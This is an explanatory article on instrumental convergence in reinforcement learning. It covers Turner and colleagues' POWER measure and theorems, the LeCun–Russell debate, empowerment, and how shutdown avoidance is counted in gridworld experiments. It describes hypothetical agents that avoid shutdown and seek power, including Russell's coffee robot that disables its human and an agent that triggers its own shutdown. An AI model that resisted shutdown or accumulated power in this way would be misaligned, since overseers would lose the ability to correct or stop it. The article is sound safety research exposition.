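# Power-seeking in reinforcement-learning agents trained on randomly sampled reward functions

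## The question and the experiment that tests it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Designers normally choose the rewards to suit a task. Some AI safety researchers have asked what happens when the rewards are chosen at random instead. In the experiment, many agents act in the same environment, each with a different reward function drawn at random, and researchers count how many still behave alike. The behaviours of interest are keeping options open, moving to positions from which most goals are achievable, and avoiding shutdown. Researchers call these behaviours power-seeking, in a minimal sense of the word. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

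### The thesis and the doubt

The question comes from an argument about advanced AI. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

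Neither argument depends on the machine having an urge to live. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He noted that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

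In 2019, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI systems can be intelligent without wanting to survive. They reasoned that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. A more recent essay, Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, also objects that the expectation that AI will want to survive relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms.

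*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the public argument that followed LeCun and Zador's article. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, responded with a toy model in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power. LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of the objective, and that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. Zador questioned whether switching off the human was optimal, since the human side might retaliate in a richer world. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is the best plan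 are close to "a set of measure 0".

Russell was right about his model, but one environment with one reward function only shows that power-seeking can happen. Zador's reply is about how often it happens, which nobody in the exchange had a way to measure. Alex Turner, the first author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this complaint in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He wrote that, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about what objective the agent may have, the participants should have been debating either the probability that seeking power is optimal or the separate probability that an agent learns to seek it.

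Formal work had begun a little earlier with Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016). *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* called the existing arguments purely philosophical and modeled an agent that gathers resources across several regions of a universe. It showed that an agent indifferent to a region loses nothing by harvesting it, provided the harvest yields at least as many resources as it uses. But the agent has a single utility function, and the model doesn't show how many utility functions would lead to the same behavior. Turner and colleagues supplied a framework for counting them, and offered it as a way to clarify the dispute between those who predicted power-seeking and those who called the prediction anthropomorphism.

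### An environment with nine cells and an off state

Counting requires a precise model of an environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the five parts of an MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The first three describe the environment, and the last two define what counts as doing well in it.

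For example, a small environment might have eleven states: a start, a shutdown state, and nine cells in a 3 by 3 grid. Every action has a certain outcome. At the start, the agent has two actions. One leads to shutdown, which is a terminal state, meaning that every action there leads back to it. The other leads to a corner of the grid. In any cell, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell, so it has three choices in a corner, four at the middle of an edge and five in the centre. No action leads from the grid to shutdown or back to the start, so the agent cannot undo its first choice.

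A reward function assigns a number to each of the eleven states. (In general, the number may also depend on the action and the next state, but most of the work on this question uses rewards that depend only on the current state.) The shutdown state gets a number too, and some reward functions give it the highest one.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each of them collects, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much less: a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its face value, so the total is

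r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth of its full value when γ = 0.5 and about 90 per cent when γ = 0.99.

Changing the discount factor can reverse the agent's choice at the start, even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose the reward function gives shutdown 0.8, the entry corner 0.3, the opposite corner 0.95 and the other seven cells 0.2 each. An agent that enters the grid has to pass through three of the 0.2 cells before it reaches the opposite corner, where it can stay. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total from shutdown is 7.2 and the best total from the grid is about 6.3, so shutdown is better. At γ = 0.99, the totals are 79.2 and about 91.2, so entering the grid is better. (Both totals leave out the reward for the start itself, which is the same either way.)

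### Optimal policies and trained policies

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on total discounted reward. Every reward function on a finite MDP has at least one. Anyone who knows the whole model can compute one without an agent taking a step, usually by value iteration. This method gives every state a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces each value with the state's own reward plus γ times the best value reachable in one move, until the values stop changing. The optimal policy moves from each state to the reachable state with the highest value. A laptop can compute this for the nine-cell example in a fraction of a second.

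*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) describes the standard assumption in reinforcement learning, which is that the agent knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. The agent tries an action, observes the next state and the reward, and builds a policy from many such samples. It does this with an algorithm such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. The resulting trained policy need not be optimal, though it often will be in a tiny environment with plenty of practice.

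With the reward function above and γ = 0.99, entering the grid is optimal. Training usually runs in episodes, so the learner returns to the start for each new attempt, even though its own actions never lead back there. If it has tried shutdown a few times and never gone far from the entry corner, it has received 0.8 from shutdown and only 0.2 or 0.3 in the grid, so it will settle on shutdown. A learner that explored more, or had better luck, would have found the far corner and chosen to enter the grid.

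### The experiment, step by step

The experiment has four steps.

1. Fix the environment. The states, actions and transitions are the same for every agent, and normally the discount factor is too. Turner and colleagues do this with the video game Pac-Man: they keep the maze and the ghosts, drop the game's own score, and ask what happens as other reward functions take its place.

2. Draw many reward functions. The simplest method draws a number between 0 and 1 for each state, independently and with every value equally likely. This is IID reward sampling (independent and identically distributed). "Random reward" here means a fixed function drawn once for each agent, not noise added to the reward signal while the agent acts.

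3. Solve or train one agent for each reward function. "Solve" means computing an optimal policy from the known model, and "train" means running a learning algorithm.

4. Put every agent in the same test situation and count how many take the action that preserves options. In the nine-cell example, that is the share of agents that enter the grid.

An agent that chose between the two starting actions by tossing a coin would enter the grid half the time, so the baseline is 50 per cent. With 1,000 reward functions, the standard error of the share that enter is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so coin tosses could not plausibly produce a result of 70 per cent. A single agent's choice is weak evidence, since its highest reward may simply be in the grid. But if a large majority of agents with unrelated rewards avoid shutdown, something about the environment favours that choice, and no survival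 instinct is needed to explain it.

Each step involves a choice that can change the count. The rewards might come from a distribution that favours some states over others, or the shutdown state might always have zero reward. The agents might be tested in a situation they met in training or in a new one. Instead of counting, some studies compute how much power each state offers, using a measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER, which is a normalised average of optimal value over the reward functions.

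### Theorems, computations and measurements

The choice at step 3 determines what the final share estimates. If every agent follows an optimal policy, the share estimates an optimality probability, which is the probability that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn from the given distribution. If the policies come from training, the share estimates how often a particular algorithm, with a particular amount of experience, produces a policy that takes that action. These correspond to the two probabilities in Turner's comment on the 2019 debate. They may be close or far apart, so one can't be inferred from the other.

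Optimality probabilities can be studied by proof, without sampling any reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, which many environments with a shutdown state have, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They noted that their results "only apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs" and that in high-dimensional environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise. In a related philosophical paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow assumes an agent with randomly selected desires and uses decision theory to ask which choices instrumental rationality favours. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's own desires. His results also concern ideal agents, since he assumes the agent chooses rationally.

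A second group of studies computes optimal policies numerically. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, drew reward functions uniformly for grids and mazes, solved each one by value iteration, and mapped how much POWER each cell offers. One of his environments is a 3 by 3 grid with the same moves as the nine-cell example, and its centre offers more POWER than its corners. Such computations can provide magnitudes that the theorems don't, and they can cover environments whose symmetries are too irregular for a proof. Where a theorem does apply, a correct computation has to agree with it, so a disagreement would point to a bug in the code or a mistake in the proof. Agreement is not evidence about agents that learn.

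The theorems apply to optimal agents. Learning agents may or may not behave the same way, because limited experience and poor exploration can both make a policy suboptimal, so only measurements on trained policies can settle the question.

Some theoretical papers are also about trained agents, which makes them easy to misclassify. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) notes that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and proves results for a much wider class of decision procedures. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) argues that the incentives probably survive training, under the simplifying assumption that training selects at random among the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received. Both papers' conclusions about trained agents depend on assumptions about training that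 themselves need testing.

People often quote results about optimal policies as if they were about trained agents, and the wording of the papers makes this easy. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* opens by describing the earlier theorems as showing that most reward functions push "reinforcement learning agents" towards power-seeking actions. The opening sentence doesn't mention that the first of those theorems is about optimal policies, though the paper goes on to treat the effect of training as an open question. Harris describes his series as an investigation of reinforcement-learning agents and concludes that it offers "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". A footnote explains that the policies are optimal ones, "learned via value iteration". Value iteration starts from a complete model of the environment, so no agent in that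 work learned anything by trial and error. His evidence bears on the probability that seeking power is optimal, and leaves open how often a learning agent would come to seek it.

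## How power and option-keeping are measured

To count the agents that preserve their options, a researcher must know which action preserves them. This is obvious in the nine-cell example, because the agent can reach nine states if it stays in the grid and only one if it shuts down. It is less obvious in a maze, or when one branch has fewer states but they are easier to reach. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which follows what philosophers call the dispositional view. Their formula represents a goal as a reward function, and the agent's ability to achieve that goal as the highest total reward it could get under that function.

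### The POWER formula

Write V(R, s) for the optimal value of state s under reward function R, meaning the discounted total that an optimal policy collects starting from s. The average of V(R, s) over many reward functions is already a rough measure of power. Turner and colleagues made two corrections to it:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(R, s) − R(s)]

The power measure subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and has no control over it. Without the subtraction, an agent could look powerful just because it started in a high-reward state. When every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the subtraction takes the same average amount off every state's score. When the distribution favours some states, it can change which states rank higher.

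The scaling factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of the discounted future rewards into a weighted average. The rewards after the current one have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the factor divides the total by the sum of the weights. That sum is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

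POWER is the average reward per step that an agent can earn from the next step onwards if it knows its reward function before it moves and then acts perfectly. If the agent had to choose its policy before the reward function was drawn, every state would score 0.5 under IID rewards between 0 and 1, because the agent couldn't adapt its policy to the rewards.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to a state with higher POWER (or higher POWER on average, if chance affects the outcome). Because this definition compares the available actions with each other, an action can seek POWER even if it leaves the agent with less than it had before.

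### Worked values

Turner and colleagues compute POWER for three states in a small environment, using uniform IID rewards between 0 and 1.

From a terminal state, the agent's only future is that same state. The average reward there is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.

From a state with two resting places, the agent can stay where it is, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It picks whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 at every discount factor. (The highest of n draws averages n/(n + 1).)

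The state with a partial loop also has one neighbour, but the agent can't rest there and has to come straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the best plan is to alternate. On the first, third and fifth steps the agent then collects the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the steps in between it collects its own state's reward, which averages 1/2. Each of those in-between steps counts γ times as much as the step before it, so

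POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. Harris says in a footnote that absolute POWER values always increase with the agent's planning horizon. That is true of his grids, where the agent can stay put in any cell, but the partial loop is a counterexample to the general claim.

In the nine-cell example, shutdown has a POWER of 0.5 at any discount factor γ. As γ approaches 1, the few steps an agent needs to cross the grid stop mattering, and the POWER of every cell depends only on the best of the nine resting places. The highest of nine reward draws averages 9/10, so each cell's POWER approaches 0.9. The start has access to all ten resting places, including shutdown, so its POWER approaches 10/11, or about 0.91. Entering the grid therefore lowers the agent's POWER by about 0.01, and shutting down lowers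 it by about 0.41. Entering the grid seeks power only in the sense that it leaves the agent with more POWER than shutting down would.

### Optimality probability, and power as a detour

POWER describes how good a state is on average, whereas optimality probability describes how often an action is the best one. (If two actions tie under some reward function, both count as optimal.)

As γ approaches 1 in the nine-cell example, entering the grid is optimal whenever the best of the ten resting places is a grid cell, which happens 90 per cent of the time. The grid's POWER is also 0.9, but the two match because rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If the rewards ran from 0 to 100, POWER would be 90 and the probability would still be 0.9. The two also differ when the agent is short-sighted. As γ approaches 0, the agent compares only the reward for shutdown with the reward for the entry corner, so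 each action is optimal half the time. But the corner's POWER is then 3/4, the average of the highest reward among its three next states, while shutdown's is 1/2.

The action that seeks more POWER can be optimal for fewer reward functions. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an environment in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, as γ approaches 1. Yet going north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and going north-east is optimal for the other 2/3.

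A simple layout reproduces these numbers. North leads to A, where the agent can stay or move on to B. North-east leads directly to B, where it can stay or move on to C and stay there. It can't return from B to A. From A the agent can reach three states where it can stay, counting A itself, so A's POWER is 3/4. From B it can reach two, so B's POWER is 2/3. But A has the highest reward of the three only a third of the time. Otherwise the agent does best by ending up in B or C, and going through A wastes a step.

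The two measures disagree because POWER accounts for the size of each advantage and optimality probability doesn't. When A is best, an agent that went north receives on average 1/4 more reward on every step. When B or C is best, it loses 3/8 on average by passing through A, but only once. The permanent gain for a third of the reward functions outweighs the one-time loss for the rest, so the mean is higher for north even though north-east is optimal for most reward functions.

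An experiment on agents like these would find that only a third of them took the POWER-seeking action. This result would be consistent with both the theorems and successful training. In the nine-cell example, this problem doesn't arise, because neither branch leads into the other and so neither can be a detour.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure that does not use reward functions. Polani and two other researchers introduced it in 2005 as a general motivation for artificial agents and a possible explanation of animal behaviour (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses. In information theory, channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender can reliably get through a noisy line. Here the agent's actions are the message sent, and its later observations are what is received.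 An agent has high empowerment if it can bring about many outcomes and tell them apart.

When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment over n steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can be in after n steps. The original demonstration used a 10 by 10 maze in which the agent could move in four directions or do nothing.

| State | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ near 1 | Empowerment over one step | States reachable eventually |
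|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Corner | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.58 bits | 9 |
| Middle of an edge | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.00 bits | 9 |
| Centre | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.32 bits | 9 |

All of the measures rank shutdown last, and Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death. The measures differ on whether the centre ranks above a corner, depending on their time horizon.

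One of Turner and colleagues' two objections to empowerment is that the choice of n, the number of steps, can be arbitrary. Suppose an agent starts at a hub and can move to any of several rooms, each of which leads straight back to the hub. After an odd number of steps it could be in any of the rooms, but after an even number it can only be in the hub. Its empowerment therefore doesn't converge as n grows, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1.

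Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent chooses one of two black states and then arrives at one of two red states. In one version, each black state leads to a different red state, so the first choice fixes the second. In the other, both red states are available from either black state. Empowerment is one bit after one step and one bit after two in both versions. But POWER is higher in the second version, because only that version lets the agent pick both the better black state and the better red one. They accept that empowerment could be fixed, perhaps by counting whole trajectories instead of end points.

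In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use a trajectory version of empowerment and find a different fault. In their example, a robot chooses between two interfaces for a human who has one of four goals and three steps to act. One interface lets the human reach any of the four goals. The other blocks all of them and gives the human seven unrelated switches. The switches allow eight choices at each step (flip one, or none), which makes 9 bits of empowerment, compared with only 3.7 bits for the useful interface. A robot that maximised the human's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave the human unable to reach any of the four goals.

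In 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the ranking of states by empowerment and the ranking by a measure of goal attainment had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These environments made agreement between the two measures more likely because every outcome was a possible goal.

POWER can have the same problem with the switches. Seven switches have 128 settings. If each setting is a separate state with its own random reward, the switches have a POWER of about 0.99 as γ approaches 1, while the useful interface, with four goals plus the option of waiting, has about 0.83. The useful interface has higher POWER only if the reward distribution reflects that nobody cares about the switches.

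Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about shutdown in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the nine-cell example, a Dreamland of 99 states would have a POWER of 0.99, and about 92 per cent of optimal agents would choose it over the grid. Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If sophisticated agents would instead see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether agents will go there, and that applies to ordinary shutdown too.

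The calculation of POWER remains valid despite this objection, but using it to predict behaviour requires a reason to think that agents could come to value the states differently. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats POWER and empowerment as two ways to condense what an agent's policies can bring about into one number. This necessarily loses some information. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations, no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks the agent's options at all. POWER always produces a ranking once someone has chosen a distribution over reward functions, but another distribution may reverse it.

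### Objections to averaging over goals

A reader of Harris's first post raised three objections in the comments, and Harris answered each of them.

The first concerns bargaining. Fred wants to buy a used car, and both he and the seller would accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. Fred publicly binds himself to pay no more than $5,000, so the seller's best response is to accept. Fred has given up options and seems to have gained power. Harris replied that the result depends on the context, and that his experiments with two agents had produced something similar. A far-sighted agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor, but only by standing at the entrance, which limited its own movements. It preferred to keep its own options open, though it valued being able to set the trap.

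Fred's case is a stronger objection to counting options than to POWER. Counting the prices Fred can still offer measures only his loss. POWER could also measure his gain, if the model includes the seller's response and what Fred can do with the money he saves.

The commenter also suggested that babies would have more power than adults, because every decision in a finite life closes off some options. Harris agreed, and proposed a test in which the agent goes to a death state after a fixed number of turns. The reasoning is right about reachable states, because a move can never increase the number of states an agent can reach. But POWER can rise at moderate discount factors, for example when an agent walks from a corner to the centre of a grid and gets closer to the other states on average. Harris's test would also need a moderate discount factor. Because death is certain, the death state's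 reward dominates the total as γ approaches 1, and the POWER of every living state approaches that of the death state.

The last objection was that averaging over reward functions makes no sense for a specialist, since a superhuman machine that could only make paperclips would still seem powerful. Harris answered that such a machine would first gain POWER, by moving to states that are also useful for making thumbtacks or pencils, and then use it up making paperclips until its POWER reached the minimum (0.5 if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1). He suggested plotting POWER along an agent's path to see whether it rises and then falls.

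This reply explains why a specialist might pass through high-POWER states, but it doesn't answer the objection that POWER ignores what a particular agent can do. POWER is a property of a state, and it assumes an agent that would act optimally under any reward function, whereas a trained policy has practised with only one. In 2023 Turner added a warning to his earlier post about this work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He stood by its technical claims but called them "practically irrelevant to alignment" because the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

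### What can be counted on trained agents

Both measures describe what the environment allows. An agent may not know what its environment allows, so *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control an agent could have from the control it believes it has. To find out what trained agents do, researchers have to count how often each behaviour occurs.

The simplest measure of power-seeking is the share of agents that avoid shutdown. This share should be compared with the rate for agents that act at random, which isn't always 50 per cent. If one of five actions leads to shutdown, random agents avoid it 80 per cent of the time on that move. An agent may also stay on because it never discovered the shutdown state, so a high avoidance rate can reflect poor exploration rather than power-seeking.

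Measured shutdown avoidance also depends on when shutdown is checked. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats an agent as not resisting shutdown if it shuts down eventually, and acknowledges that this includes agents that resist for a while first. A count at a fixed early step would flag those agents, but would also flag agents that were only finishing a task. A low avoidance count can also miss unwanted behavior. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a grid in which stepping on a certain tile can trigger a shutdown signal. If the reward for shutdown is large enough, the best policy is to keep stepping back onto the tile until the signal comes. The count would record this agent as perfectly compliant, although it is trying to get itself switched off.

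Even a reliable count of an agent's choices does not show its motive. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Migliarini et al. (2026) gave a small language model a choice between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. They warn that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. The same caution applies to agents trained on random reward functions.

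*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a more graded measure from Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They score gridworld agents on Neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible lifespan, and on Usefulness, which measures how well it collects coins given its lifespan. Usefulness helps distinguish an agent that is indifferent to shutdown from one that is merely incompetent. Cullen and colleagues trained their agents with a reward designed to produce neutrality, but researchers could apply the same scores to agents with random rewards.

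Another possible measure is the number of agents that reach high-POWER states, but the result depends on when they are counted. Far-sighted optimal agents in the nine-cell grid end up in whichever cell has the highest reward, so only one in nine finishes in the centre and four in nine finish in a corner. A count of final positions would therefore show no preference for the centre. Recording the whole path, as Harris suggested, would show agents that pass through the centre, but some of them would do so only because it lies on the way to their final cell.

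Researchers can also count the states an agent can still reach. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a related count that takes little compute as a stand-in for POWER. It adds up the number of directly reachable states at each state the policy visits, and notes whether the policy stays in one place forever. Such counts need no reward distribution, but they ignore how long the agent can remain in each state. An agent can reach two states from either the partial loop or the state with two resting places, but as γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 7/12 for the first and 2/3 for the second. A count of reachable states also doesn't show whether the agent has learned how to get to them. For agents that are not optimal, Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually use for each reward function.

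## What the theorems predict for optimal policies

Researchers who count how many trained agents avoid shutdown need to know how many optimal agents would avoid it in the same environment. They could compute optimal policies for a large sample of reward functions and count the ones that avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues showed that part of the answer follows from the environment's layout alone. They showed this by swapping rewards between states and counting the results.

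### Swapping the ghost and the cherry

In a simplified Pac-Man game with three possible outcomes, a ghost is just to the left of the player. Going left means meeting the ghost and ending the game, while going right lets the player end up with either a cherry or an apple. Only the final outcome earns reward. If the reward function gives 10 to the ghost outcome, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, the optimal policy goes left. Swapping the ghost and cherry rewards makes going right optimal.

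The same swap works on every reward function that favours going left. If the ghost outcome has the highest reward, the swap gives that reward to the cherry, which the player can only get by going right. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating it recovers the original. So every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and at least as many reward functions favour right as left.

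They can be outnumbered, though, because some reward functions favour right both before and after the swap. There are six ways to assign the three numbers:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry turns the top two rows into the next two. It turns the last two rows into each other, and both favour going right because the apple keeps the reward of 10. The argument treats death like any other outcome. Death is best in only two of the six cases because it is one outcome, while going right leads to two.

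### What "most" means

An orbit is the set of all reward functions that come from reassigning one function's rewards among the states, so the six rows above form an orbit. For a choice between two actions, Turner and colleagues' definition amounts to this: going right is at least as good as going left "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit,

number of members that make right strictly better ≥ number of members that make left strictly better.

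Ties count for neither side. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it.

In the nine-cell example, only some orbits are lopsided. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other ten has an orbit of eleven members, one for each place the 1 could go. When γ is between 0 and 1, nine members make entering the grid better, one makes shutdown better, and one is a tie because the agent collects the start's reward whatever it does. If the 1 is replaced with −1, the agent should enter the grid when the −1 is on shutdown, and shut down when it is on the entry corner. The other nine members are ties, because the agent can avoid a bad cell further in by staying in the corner. One member therefore favors each option, which still satisfies the definition.

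### The results and their conditions

When the agent keeps moving, rewards along the way count too, so Turner and colleagues compare whole futures. They describe each policy's future by how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. Action A's futures "contain a copy" of action B's if swapping some pairs of states turns every future available after B into one available after A. In the nine-cell example, the only future after shutdown is staying in the shutdown state forever. Swapping the shutdown state with the entry corner turns this into staying in the corner forever, which the agent can also do.

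Their Proposition 6.9 applies when the futures after an action a contain a copy of those after another action b. Both of its parts hold at every discount factor.

- If the agent can never return to its current state after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most reward distributions (with bounded rewards).
- If the agent can only reach the states beyond a and b by taking one of those two actions now, or an equivalent one, then a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions.

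If action *a* also offers another future that is the only optimal one under some reward function, the reverse claims are false, so the tendency runs in only one direction.

The nine-cell example meets these conditions, but many environments don't, because the copy has to match step for step. Turner and colleagues illustrate their theory with an eight-state environment. From the start, the agent can shut down, go left into one room or go right into another. Each room has an entrance, where the agent can't stay, and two further states. The agent can stay in either of these in the right room, but in only one of them in the left room. The right room contains a copy of the left one, so the proposition covers the choice between rooms. It doesn't cover the choice between a room and shutdown, because the agent can shut down immediately but has to pass through an entrance before it can stay in a room.

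Thorstad overlooks this in his summary of the theory, where he concludes that going left is at least as good as shutting down for most reward functions at any discount factor. A counterexample is the orbit with a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in the other seven. If the 0 is on shutdown, going left is optimal and shutting down isn't. If it is on the left-hand entrance, or on the one state in that room where the agent can stay, shutting down is optimal and going left isn't. The two options tie in the other five members, so shutting down is better in two members and going left in one. Thorstad's philosophical objections don't depend on this step, but the counterexample shows why Turner and colleagues use a different result for shutdown.

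That result concerns agents that maximise average reward per step, which amounts to taking γ to 1. This average depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. Anything temporary, including reward lost while passing through an entrance, has no effect. Theorem 6.13 considers two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither shares any states with patterns outside the two sets that could be best for some reward function. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one.

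Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single resting place, a state where the agent can stay. If the agent can also reach a second resting place, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the first is optimal at least as often as ending up there. If it can reach a third as well, the converse does not hold. When the first resting place is a terminal state, an agent that ends up elsewhere never entered it. The paper therefore concludes that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

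The full Pac-Man game easily satisfies the corollary. In the paper's example, the player dies if it goes left and can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going any other way. The example represents death as a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the maze, so dying later in another corridor counts as a different terminal state. Many of the alternatives to dying immediately are therefore deaths that happen later. The corollary predicts that most agents won't die on this move, but not that they will survive for long.

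All these results assume a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that always knows which state it is in. They allow randomness, but irregular randomness can keep one part of the environment from matching another. Turner and colleagues think the symmetry that Theorem 6.13 requires is common in the structured environments that reinforcement-learning researchers use. For example, if an agent can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns of behavior divide into three similar sets.

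### A prediction for the nine-cell example

The inequality holds for most distributions in an orbit, but an experimenter who draws rewards at random doesn't sample from all of them. If the rewards are IID, swapping the rewards of two states leaves the distribution unchanged. The distribution is therefore the only member of its orbit, and the inequality must hold for it. So in the nine-cell example, entering the grid must be optimal at least as often as shutting down, at every discount factor.

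This guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least 50 per cent of reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the actual share is 90 per cent. The rewards don't have to be uniformly distributed, because under any continuous distribution ties have probability zero and each of the ten resting places is equally likely to have the highest reward. The share is the same within a single orbit. Of the 39,916,800 ways to assign eleven different rewards to the eleven states, exactly a tenth give shutdown the highest reward of the ten resting places.

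Researchers can't run an experiment at γ = 1 with ordinary value iteration, so they need to know how far the figure falls at lower discount factors. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the agent enters the grid if (1 − γ) times the optimal value of the entry corner is greater than the reward for shutdown. A uniform random number falls below x with probability x, so

share that enter = average of (1 − γ) × V(R, corner).

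This can't exceed 0.9, the average reward of the best cell. A lower limit comes from a simple policy that walks straight to the best cell and stays there. The other eight cells average 0.45, so if the best cell is d steps from the corner, this policy earns a discounted average of 0.45 + 0.45γᵈ. One cell is 0 steps away, two are 1 step away, three are 2 steps away, two are 3 steps away and one is 4 steps away. Averaging over them gives these limits:

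| Discount factor | Optimal agents that enter the grid |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 to 90 per cent |
| 0.9 | 82 to 90 per cent |
| 0.99 | 89 to 90 per cent |

At γ = 0.9, a result of 84 per cent could be correct for optimal agents, so it wouldn't show that agents had failed to learn.

The number of agents also limits what an experiment can show. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of drawing a reward function that favours shutdown, the number that shut down will vary as follows:

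| Agents | Expected number that shut down | Standard error | Range in about 95 per cent of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 4 to 16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 81 to 119 |

A sample of either 100 or 1,000 agents is easily large enough to distinguish optimal agents from agents that choose by coin toss, about half of which would shut down. A modest failure of training is harder to detect. If 14 per cent of trained agents shut down, the result is only 1.3 standard errors above the prediction with 100 agents, but 4.2 with 1,000. An experimenter can avoid most of this problem by computing the optimal policy for each agent's reward function and comparing its choice with the agent's, because chance in the draw of reward functions then affects the trained and optimal shutdown counts equally.

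### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 6.13 concerns where average-optimal agents end up, not which actions they take to get there. As the north and north-east example showed, the action that leads to more POWER can be a detour for most reward functions. That action is optimal for most reward functions at a fork where each action leads to its own separate set of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The start of the nine-cell example is such a fork, and Turner and colleagues think these forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

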